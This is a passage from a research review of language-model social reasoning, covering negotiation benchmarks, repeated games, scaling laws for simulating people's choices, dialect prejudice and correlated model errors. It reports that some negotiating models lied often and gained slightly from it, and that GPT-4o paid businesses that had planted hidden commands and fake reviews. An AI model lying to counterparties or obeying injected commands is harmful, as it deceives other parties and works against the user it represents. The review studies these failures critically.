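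An earlier experiment supports the idea that models settle too soon. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which language models represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one.

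The agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Microsoft later gave the top figure as 93%, but the original paper reports 100% for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some conditions. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 in a market for building contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

These percentages don't measure how much the habit harms customers. In a related test of whether agents favour the business at the top of a list, Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses, so taking the first proposal did no harm if the proposals were identical too. Better evidence of harm comes from a test that gave agents more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4%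 with Claude Sonnet 4. The longer lists included more unsuitable businesses, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents accepted poor early proposals from these businesses.

The agents could recognise a good offer under easier conditions. When the search returned only the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for their customers. Some newer models also resisted manipulation better. GPT-4o often paid businesses that had put fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did.

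### GPT-5 against business students

Neither of these experiments included people, so they can't show whether a person would have negotiated better. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, February 2026) compared GPT-5 with students who had just taken a negotiation course at an American business school. GPT-5 did better than the students at bargaining over a price and about as well when a deal involved several issues.

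In the price task, GPT-5 negotiated to buy a property from a student. Zhu and colleagues measured each side's gain compared with walking away and calculated its share of the total gain, which for a price is the same as outcome optimality. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the total gain on average and the students got 39.7%. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students both with and without extra software that helped it plan.

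| | Microsoft's marketplace | PieArena's price task |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | four models, including GPT-5.4 | GPT-5 |
| Seller | Gemini 3 Flash | business students |
| Who speaks first | the seller, with a price above the buyer's limit | either side, at random |
| Maximum number of rounds | 10 | 6 |
| Buyer's average share | near 0 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.4 is a newer model from the same family as GPT-5, so the difference between 0.60 and nearly zero probably has more to do with the tests than with the models' basic ability. A student may be easier to bargain with than a model instructed to sell at a high price. The students also made the opening offer in only about half of the sessions, and that offer didn't have to be above GPT-5's limit.

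The selection of models differed too. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and chose 13, most of which had passed two preliminary tests. One tested whether a model would walk away when no deal could suit both sides, a useful skill for a buyer facing an excessive price.

GPT-5 may have outperformed the students partly because it was always the buyer. No pairs of students did the same task, so there is no comparison to show whether the task favored buyers. The students also negotiated for course credit and a chance to win money, rather than with their own money at stake. The result is still strong evidence that a language model can hold out for a good price, since a buyer that accepted anything within its limit would have won far less than 60%.

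The second task was to negotiate a job offer covering several issues, such as salary and start date. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 used the planning software. Over 40 sessions, the students won 53.8% of the gains and GPT-5 won 46.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

When a deal covers several issues, the total gain is no longer fixed. A candidate who cares most about salary and a company that cares most about the start date can both do better if each gives way on the issue it cares less about. Zhu and colleagues measured the joint gain in another job negotiation, in which 23 pairs of students played each other and each model played 20 games against a copy of itself. The table shows the joint gain as a percentage of the highest possible.

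| Pair | Without planning software | With planning software |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| Two students | 87.4 | not tested |
| Two copies of Grok-3 | 85.4 | 96.2 |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 | 80.5 | 89.5 |
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 90.3 |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 86.0 |

OpenAI's models went from significantly below the students with GPT-4.1 to significantly above them with GPT-5. But Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than GPT-5, was significantly below the students without the software. Two copies of the same model may also understand each other more easily than a model and a person would.

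The software makes a model track what the other side seems to want and then plan its next move. It helped the weaker models most, and with it no model did significantly worse than the students. This resembles the results for group conversations, where models did much better when they first wrote down what each person knew. The written record may also help for a less social reason, because a model negotiating five or six issues has a lot to remember.

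Better arithmetic probably accounts for some of the progress between generations. GPT-4.1 passed Zhu and colleagues' check on its calculations 5.4% of the time, compared with 99.6% for GPT-5, and the pass rate rose from 15.3% for Grok-3 to 93.5% for Grok-4. A model that miscalculates what a package is worth can't trade issues well, however well it understands the other side. But Grok-3 came close to the students' joint gain despite its low score, so correct arithmetic is not essential.

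Some of the strongest negotiators also lied often. A language model judged the transcripts and found lies at a rate of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok-4. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in those over price alone, where claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Models that lied more than their opponents won slightly larger shares. A high score for outcome optimality therefore doesn't show that an agent negotiated in a way its user would approve of.

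### Missing what both sides want

In some negotiations, both sides want the same thing on one issue. A company and a candidate may both prefer an early start date, for example. Neither side has to give anything up to agree on it, but they have to notice that they want the same thing. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice this.

Their study, published in September 2026, has 40 scenarios about job offers and supply contracts. Each scenario has five issues with five possible settings each, which makes 3,125 possible packages. Each side gets its own table of how many points each setting is worth. On one issue the two sides want the same setting, on another they want opposite things equally strongly, and two others matter much more to one side than to the other, so both can gain by trading. The fifth issue matters little to either side.

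Models from two families held 160 negotiations and reached agreement in 96.2% of them. Li and colleagues then compared the deals with the average of all packages that both sides would have accepted:

| | Models' deals | Average acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| No other package is better for one side without being worse for the other | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Best setting on the issue where both sides agree | 23.4% | 24.8% |

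The models lost significantly less joint value than a random acceptable package would have, but the other two differences could easily be due to chance. On the issue where both sides wanted the same thing, 76.6% of the deals missed the best setting. Deception was not the main cause, since the models lost 19.5% of the joint value when told to describe their priorities truthfully and 21.6% when free to mislead, a difference that was not significant.

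People make this mistake too. Li and colleagues cite experiments from around 1990 in which human negotiators wrongly assumed that their interests conflicted. But no people negotiated in these 40 scenarios, so it is unclear whether they would have done better than the models. The study also doesn't name the two model families, so we can't tell from its results whether newer or larger models improve.

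To find out why the deals were poor, the team gave the finished transcripts to a model and asked what one of the negotiators wanted. The model identified that negotiator's top priority about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the shared interest 37% of the time. It did no better answering as a participant than as an outsider.

In the most informative experiment, the outsider model had its own points table. It identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's, but only 51.6% of the time when its table was reversed. The transcript was the same in both cases, so a reader relying on it alone would have done equally well in both. The model apparently attributed some of its own preferences to the negotiator. A model negotiating for a user could make the same error by assuming that the seller cares about whatever the user cares about.

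Li and colleagues also argue that the models follow the conversation better than they understand the people in it. Their evidence is that a model correctly predicted what its partner believed about it 72.5% of the time, even though the partner's belief was right only 51.2% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks because one model answered all of these questions for both sides, so the 72.5% may partly measure how consistent that model's answers about the same transcript were.

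It is also unclear how much a better understanding of the other side would improve the deals. The team split the negotiations in half by how accurately the model read its partner. The more accurate half reached the best setting on the shared issue more often (26.7% against 18.8%) but lost nearly as much joint value (20.0% against 21.3%).

### Cooperation and coordination in repeated games

Most negotiations in these studies happen only once, so the reputation a model earns can't affect its later deals. To study longer relationships, researchers use simple games that the same two players repeat many times. Van Duijn and colleagues review this work in their 2026 textbook and conclude that language models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly", and that neither larger models nor standard reasoning methods reliably help.

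The claim about cooperation comes mainly from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do well if both cooperate, but a player does even better by defecting while the other cooperates. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Fontana and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at different rates, and found all three at least as cooperative as a typical person.

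Not all models cooperate readily, however. Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. In a study by Akata and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, even if the other player resumed cooperating. These models differ so much that their average behavior is a poor guide to how any one of them would act for a user.

The evidence on coordination comes from a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Suppose that when they choose the same concert, the one who prefers it gets 3 points and the other gets 2. If each insists on their own favourite, both get nothing. If they take turns choosing the concert, each can average 2.5 points.

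People typically learn to take turns, but in the study by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round. When asked, it could predict that the other player would alternate, but it didn't use that prediction when choosing. Having it predict the other player's move before each choice improved coordination significantly. This is similar to reminding a model that Mary doesn't know about the mould before asking whether she will buy the chips.

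The broader claim about size and reasoning has less support. The textbook's evidence on size comes largely from one comparison in *EgoSocialArena*, a 2024 test in which Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored about the same. *GTBench*, another 2024 test, used ten games, including noughts and crosses, poker and bargaining, and found GPT-4 ahead of most open models in the more complex ones. This result doesn't settle the question either, because GPT-4 differs from those models in more than size.

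*GTBench* found that prompting models to reason step by step did not always help. But the best model in *EgoSocialArena* was a reasoning model, o1-preview, which was still at least 11% behind people. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to logical and mathematical ability. In *Decrypto* (2025), a word-guessing game in which players have to anticipate what a partner will understand, reasoning models did worse than older models without reasoning. All the models did worse than both people and a simple program that compares word meanings.

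The textbook's conclusion is therefore a fair summary of mixed results, but most of those results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's models improved greatly at trading one issue for another between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both newer than any model named in the studies of repeated games. We don't know whether GPT-5 would take turns in the concert hall game, but this would be easy to test because the game needs only two choices per round.

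## Predicting what people will choose: the scaling-law study

Social scientists would like models to predict how whole populations will respond, so that they could try out a survey or an experiment before paying real participants. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether these predictions improve as models grow. Its main models share one design and the same training text, so the study isolates the effect of scale much better than a comparison of commercial models can.

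They used three tasks:

- **Survey opinions.** The model reads a description of a group, such as working-class women born between 1981 and 1996 in rural Bangladesh, and then a question from the World Values Survey, such as how important family is to them. It has to predict what share of the group chose each answer. The questions cover 17 countries and territories.
- **Choices in experiments.** Psych-101 is a large collection of psychology experiments in text form. In one, a participant presses one of four keys and wins points. The model reads that T paid 80 points, Y paid 81 and P paid 61, and predicts which key the participant pressed next.
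- **Later answers in a panel study.** *Americans' Changing Lives* interviewed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. The model reads somebody's earlier answers, for example about how often they phone friends, and predicts their answer in 2019.

In all three, the right answer is whatever people actually said or did.

### The scaling law

Researchers measure a model's error on such tasks as a loss, which is lower for better predictions. For a single choice, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the person chose. It is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.11 for 90%. For the survey, Ziems and colleagues compared two sets of percentages with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

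D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the group that chose answer i and qᵢ is the share the model predicted. D is zero if the two match exactly. If a group splits evenly between two answers, a model that predicts 80% and 20% has a loss of 0.22, and one that predicts 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.51.

A scaling law relates the loss to the computing power used in training:

log L = β log C + α

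L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, β is the slope of the line, and α sets its overall level. Because the line relates the logarithms of L and C, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^β. With β = −0.25, that factor is about 0.56, so a loss of 0.80 would fall to 0.45 after one tenfold increase and to 0.25 after two.

To estimate the line, the team used 85 base models with the design of Alibaba's Qwen3, all pretrained on the same collection of web text. The models have 0.2 to 12 billion parameters and were trained with 10^18 to 10^20 operations. The same amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, so the team included several combinations at each amount and drew the line through the best ones.

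Compute explained 85% of the variation in loss for survey opinions, 97% for choices in experiments and 88% for the panel study. Nobody had trained these models on social tasks, so they must have learned to make such predictions from ordinary web text. But these percentages measure only how closely the results follow a line, which could still be almost flat or describe models that all predict poorly. The fit also uses far fewer than 85 points, because it includes only the best combination at each compute budget.

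### General capability and under-represented countries

The 85 models are too weak to show how useful a large model would be, so Ziems and colleagues then tested 35 other base models with up to 70 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. These models differ in design and training text, so the team needed a common scale to compare them.

The researchers built a general-capability score from the models' results on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and following instructions. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of test results that varies most between models. This sum captured 62% of the variation in the results.

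The score explained 60% of the variation between models in how well they predicted Canadian opinions, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. For Canada, loss had a correlation of −0.78 with a test of common sense but only −0.38 with a programming test. The negative numbers mean that models with better test results tended to have lower loss. Progress in programming may therefore do little to improve predictions of people's opinions.

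The team suspected that the models had been trained on too little text about some countries. They counted how often the names of ten large cities per country appeared in a sample of a billion tokens of the web text. Canada's appeared 27,107 times, Pakistan's 3,627 times and Myanmar's 761 times. The more often a country's cities appeared, the better general capability predicted the models' success there, with a rank correlation of 0.8. This correlation is very uncertain because the published counts cover only eight countries. The fit was also weakest for Pakistan, although its cities appeared almost five times as often as Myanmar's.

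More compute can help even where the link with general capability is weak. In the controlled set, compute explained about 90% of the variation in loss for Myanmar. The two results could both hold if more compute helps when the training text stays the same, but differences between model families depend more on which text developers choose. For example, a company can raise its model's general score by adding mathematics and code to the training text, which would teach the model nothing about Myanmar.

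### Eighty-three times more compute

The study also estimates how much more compute would close some of the gaps. Among the 35 models, the lowest average loss was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. The slope for Myanmar is −0.25, and Ziems and colleagues calculate

10^(0.48 / 0.25) ≈ 83,

so that the loss would approach zero with about 83 times more compute.

This calculation subtracts 0.25 from the loss for every tenfold increase in compute. The scaling law instead multiplies the loss by 0.56 each time. By that rule, 83 times more compute would bring the loss to

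0.48 × 83^(−0.25) ≈ 0.16,

which leaves a third of the original error, and each further halving would take another 16 times more compute. If −0.25 is instead the slope of the loss itself, the line predicts a loss below zero beyond 83 times, which is impossible for this measure.

The loss would probably not reach zero anyway, because some groups in the survey have only about 30 respondents per question. With four possible answers, sampling error alone would give even a perfect model an expected loss of about 0.05 on such a group.

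The estimate also takes its slope from small models and its starting point from much larger ones. Yi 1.5 34B, one of the 35, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 7 × 10^23 operations, more than 7,000 times the top of the range the team used to fit the line. The team notes that another scaling law made an accurate prediction 300 times beyond its largest run, but advises treating its own figures as rough magnitudes.

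In the panel study, Yi 1.5 34B predicted 65% of the 2019 answers correctly, and the scaling-law study estimates that reaching 70% would take over 1,000 times more compute. If the relationship between loss and accuracy holds, accuracy could never exceed 77%. Part of this limit may come from people rather than models, since people's lives change for reasons that their earlier answers don't reveal.

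### Where scale did not help

Ziems and colleagues expect that scale alone will not solve at least a third of the psychology experiments. In one, the loss did not fall as compute increased. In seven others, a lower loss was only weakly related to predicting more choices correctly.

That can happen because accuracy depends only on the option to which a model gives the highest probability. Suppose a model raises its probability for what a person chose from 5% to 30%, but still gives another option 40%. Its loss falls from 3.0 to 1.2, but its prediction is still wrong. The lower loss would be useful progress for a researcher who wants to know how a group's choices will divide.

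To find out whether models did worst on some tasks only because they lacked relevant training, the team fine-tuned them (trained them further) on the experiments in Psych-101. They used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion, and tested them on participants who were not in the training data. The table shows the five tasks with the weakest results and, as controls, two that had scaled well.

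| What participants did | Variation in loss explained by compute | Variation in accuracy explained by loss | After fine-tuning, did the largest model significantly beat the smallest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose among options with steady, unrelated rewards (control) | 97% | 61% | yes |
| Chose products using more and less reliable reviews (control) | 57% | 86% | yes |
| Explored new options, in a study of impatience | 39% | 0% | yes |
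| Chose between gambles | 57% | 1% | no |
| Learned several tasks without forgetting earlier ones | 82% | 8% | no |
| Learned related tasks that could need different strategies | 84% | 11% | no |
| Chose among options with related rewards | 0% | 75% | no |

One of the five tasks recovered after fine-tuning. Its participants were psychology students in Arizona, and the team suggests that the base models did poorly because of a mismatch with this population, which fine-tuning corrected. On the other four tasks, larger models were not significantly better than smaller ones.

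The controls show that the method could detect an advantage from size, but the four negative results are still fairly weak evidence. The test set had records from only 520 participants across the whole collection, or little more than 20 per experiment if they were evenly spread. The team attributes the result on related tasks to noise. Also, 8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

Whether scale appears to help can depend on the range of models tested, as in the task of choosing among options with related rewards. If two slot machines tend to pay well together, a good result on one is a reason to try the other. People and models may use different shortcuts to discover such patterns. In the controlled set, compute made no difference on this task, and neither did model size after fine-tuning. But among the 35 larger models, more capable models did better, and general capability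 explained 36% of the variation in loss. Performance may therefore start to improve only at a larger scale.

Gambles are also only a partial exception, because scale seems to help with some predictions about risk. Most people are risk-averse. Given a choice between a certain $45 and a coin toss for $100, many take the $45, although the coin toss is worth $50 on average. A model has to predict that preference, regardless of any biases in its own judgements. Psych-101 contains two large sets of such choices, and only one is among the five weakest tasks. On the other, the loss fell reliably with compute, and general capability explained 46% of the variation.

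### Models after post-training

All these results come from base models choosing among a few fixed answers, a format that makes the loss easy to calculate. They don't cover open conversation or the post-trained models that most people use.

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models of both kinds on 20 collections of survey answers, moral dilemmas and other choices. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the human percentages, and 0 means no better than giving every answer the same probability. Scores rose with size for both kinds of model, which supports the scaling result. But the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 40.8, and letting it reason first lowered its score to 39.5.

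Post-training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but made them worse where opinions were most divided. Overall, post-trained models with more than 10 billion parameters usually beat their base versions. The comparison was not quite even, though, because Hu, Baumann and colleagues asked the post-trained models to state percentages but read the base models' predictions from next-token probabilities.

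Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, showed that the effect of post-training depends on how the predictions are obtained. They gave three pairs of base and post-trained models 59 questions about the economy. In one version, the model stated what percentage of Americans would choose each answer. In the other, it answered repeatedly as an individual, and the researchers counted the answers. For the 32-billion-parameter pair, post-training reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.35 when the models stated percentages. When they answered as individuals, it raised the error from 0.44 to 0.64, which is worse than the 0.58 for treating all answers as equally likely.

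Post-trained models simulate individuals badly because they give too few different answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, and it answered "42" 78% of the time. When it played the same survey respondent 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Asking it for the percentages instead cut the error from 0.46 to 0.22. The model still contained the knowledge, and a researcher who needs only percentages can get it by asking for them.

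A simulated society needs individuals who differ, and post-training can harm this variation much more for some countries than for others. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared how widely models' and people's answers to the World Values Survey varied in 12 countries. The answers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model had 1.22 times the human spread. The first stage of post-training cut this to 0.59 times and made the answers only 0.9 percentage points more accurate.

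Training a post-trained version of the model on the survey itself raised accuracy to 57.9%, the best result in the study, compared with 52.6% for always giving the most common answer to each question. The trained model kept 70–87% of the spread in human answers for Western and other rich, industrialised countries, but only 11% for Nigeria, where it answered almost as if everyone agreed. So even when developers train a model for this purpose, a better average score can hide a worse picture of an under-represented population.

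Newer commercial models have not clearly fixed the lack of variety. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on people's answers to a personality questionnaire and their moves in economic games. The table compares older and newer models from two companies.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts a person's answer from their demographics | 29.2% | 32.4% | 29.7% | 30.7% |
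| Predicts it from their other answers | 46.4% | 48.0% | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| Average error on the next move in repeated games (scale of 0–100) | 18.1 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 17.7 |
| Spread of predictions (human spread = 1) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The newer models predicted individual answers slightly better, but with 1,000 questions per task, differences this small could be due to chance. The spread of their predictions hardly changed. Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained on psychology experiments, was among the worst at predicting individuals, although its predictions had 0.93 of the spread of human answers.

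### When better reasoning predicts worse

A model that plays a game well may still predict people's choices in it poorly. *CogJev* (2026) includes a task in which participants could pay to uncover hidden rewards before acting. A Qwen model earned more than any other open model when it played for itself, but it predicted people's choices worse than uniform guessing. The contrast is partly artificial, because only the model could uncover rewards for free.

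The same problem may explain why larger models do not always do better. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that the small GPT-4.1-Nano simulated users better than the full GPT-4.1, and that longer reasoning did not help GPT-5. The study suggests that larger models may give overly rational answers. Real users often neglect security because they are busy with something else.

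The strongest evidence comes from *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people made while bargaining, trading or playing other games over several rounds. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, and its advantage grew with model size. In bargaining, the base model's correlation with human choices was typically higher than the post-trained model's by 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and by 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

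Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart argue that post-training teaches models how people ought to act. In repeated games, people also retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, and the people who rate a model's answers are unlikely to reward that behavior. The bargaining results support this. In the first round, before anyone had a reason to retaliate, the post-trained model won 61 comparisons and the base model won 32. From the second round on, the base model won 82 and the post-trained model won 4. However, all the participants played against language models or model-generated moves, and they may have behaved differently with a human opponent.

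Post-trained models also did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once. People's choices in these games were closer to game-theoretic recommendations, and so were the post-trained models' predictions. On choices between gambles, post-trained models did better in 62 of 90 comparisons. Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, so the scaling study's flat results for gambles may not apply to post-trained models.

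## Are the persistent failures built in? Pretraining, shared errors and targeted training

Some social-reasoning failures have persisted through several generations of models. One explanation is that they are built in: models absorb a bias from their training text so early, and encode it so deeply, that neither scaling nor later tuning removes it. OLMo 2's preference for an object's old location may be an example, because it appeared during pretraining and was stronger in larger models.

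The argument combines three claims, which researchers can test separately:

- Models learn these biases in pretraining and keep them through later tuning.
- Models from unrelated families share them.
- Training aimed directly at them fails.

Only resistance to targeted training would make a failure permanent. A bias could come from pretraining and appear in every model family, yet disappear after training on a few hundred well-chosen examples.

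### Swapping the tuning data

A finished assistant has been through both pretraining and post-training, so testing it can't show which caused a bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separates their effects by swapping tuning data between models.

The team used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developer had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. Google had tuned T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The team tuned each base model on each collection separately, three times with different random settings, to make 12 models. Models tuned on the same data should resemble each other if the tuning data cause the biases, while models built on the same base should resemble each other if pretraining does.

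The team measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. Some are social, such as stereotyping and favouring one's own group, but many are not. Each test compares the model's answers to two versions of a prompt. In the test for anchoring, one version asks what percentage the model would allocate to some purpose, and the other first asks whether it would allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model's answer shifted in the direction of the bias.

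Each model therefore has a list of 32 scores, and the distance between two lists shows how much two models differ. The team grouped the models in several ways and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. For one model, this is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to models in its own group and b is its average distance to those in the other group. A score of 1 means that the groups are completely separate, and 0 means that the grouping explains nothing.

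| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Pretraining clearly mattered more than the tuning data. But 0.104 is a low score, and models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to the other models. Much of the variation comes from other sources, including chance. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated each model's original tuning, the average bias scores correlated with those of the developers' versions at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

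The word "planted" in the title also needs some qualification. One test measures whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is. Both base models scored close to zero on one part of this test (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After the original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the team swapped the tuning data, most models built on OLMo still scored below zero and most built on T5 still scored above it. So the bias hardly showed before tuning, but the base model largely determined its direction.

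OLMo and T5 differ in network design and size as well as in their pretraining text, so this comparison can't show which difference matters. The team found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned. Those two base models have very similar designs and 7 billion parameters each, so their data or other details of pretraining are a more likely cause.

The experiment is good evidence that general instruction tuning leaves much of a base model's pattern of biases in place. It is much weaker evidence about whether the biases can be removed, because neither collection was meant to remove them and the team did not use preference training. Preference data slightly rewards flattery, which suggests that later training can also add to a problem that pretraining started.

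### Prejudice about dialect

Prejudice against African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, is the best-known example of a social bias that persisted through both scaling and post-training. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested what models infer about people from the way they write. They adapted a sociolinguistic method called the matched guise, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects.

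The team used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent". Unmatched tweets gave similar results. The prompt never mentions race, so the team calls any difference covert prejudice. To measure overt prejudice, they asked the models directly about African Americans.

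The two measures gave opposite results for GPT-4. The adjectives it associated most strongly with African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The prejudice also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the eight models in this part of the study convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English.

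Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice. This is inverse scaling, at least among the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT models of the time. To study human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and rated how favourable their top adjectives were, from −2 to 2:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
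| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the second row was not significant. GPT-3.5 differs from GPT-3 in more than human feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback. It does show that a model's statements about a group can improve greatly while its judgements of individual members barely change.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because the web contains both open racism and mockery of the dialect, but developers filter out and train against only the open racism. If so, the covert prejudice survived because nobody had tried to remove it, and its survival doesn't show that it can't be removed. Other stages of training may even reinforce it. According to earlier research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because quality filters remove so much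 of it. Reward models, which score answers during preference training, were also about 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect.

The prejudice persisted in newer models in a later test. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three rated the standard English versions more favourably. The difference was largest for traits such as "articulation", at about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and smallest for "determination", at less than 0.2.

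The bias grew when a model saw both versions together, as it might when comparing two job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average difference increased by about half. The models judged the tweet and not its author, so these ratings are not directly comparable with the earlier results. A low rating for articulation may partly reflect informal spelling.

The studies disagree about overt prejudice. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse when the two versions appeared together. Hofmann and colleagues found that newer models described African Americans favourably when race was named. Their prompts differed, since Kondapally's named a way of writing and Hofmann's a group of people. But *Aligning to What?* (2025) also asked models about African Americans directly, and it found unfavourable associations in every model it tested. Human feedback therefore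 doesn't reliably remove even overt prejudice.

### Do unrelated models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. To test for shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time.

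The team used the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The questions on both are multiple-choice and mostly about academic and professional knowledge.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs of models above chance | 97.5% | 100% |

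Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the team's regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed. For two that were each one standard deviation more accurate, it predicts about 74%.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They used a different measure, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options instead of only its final choice.

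The comparison with chance makes this agreement look more surprising than it is. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who got a question wrong would probably also agree more than a third of the time. Mistakes in the answer key also add to the agreement, because two models that both choose the right answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong. This affects the most accurate models most, since they make few real mistakes. Neither problem is likely to explain all of the agreement, but both could help explain why it rises with accuracy.

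Models from different companies may also be related. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the models.

Most of these questions don't involve social reasoning, but the study also had 20 models rate how well applicants suited a job, using 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions. The team rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. Errors were strongly correlated across models, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies.

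Such correlations could affect real applicants. Suppose 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If they ranked people at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, would get no interviews. When each employer in the team's simulation used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of this increase is justified, because a poorly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere. But when one model wrongly ranks an applicant low, the others often will too.

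### Shared text or shared design?

Errors that appear in many model families could come from the transformer design they share or from the text they were trained on. Several results suggest that the text is the source.

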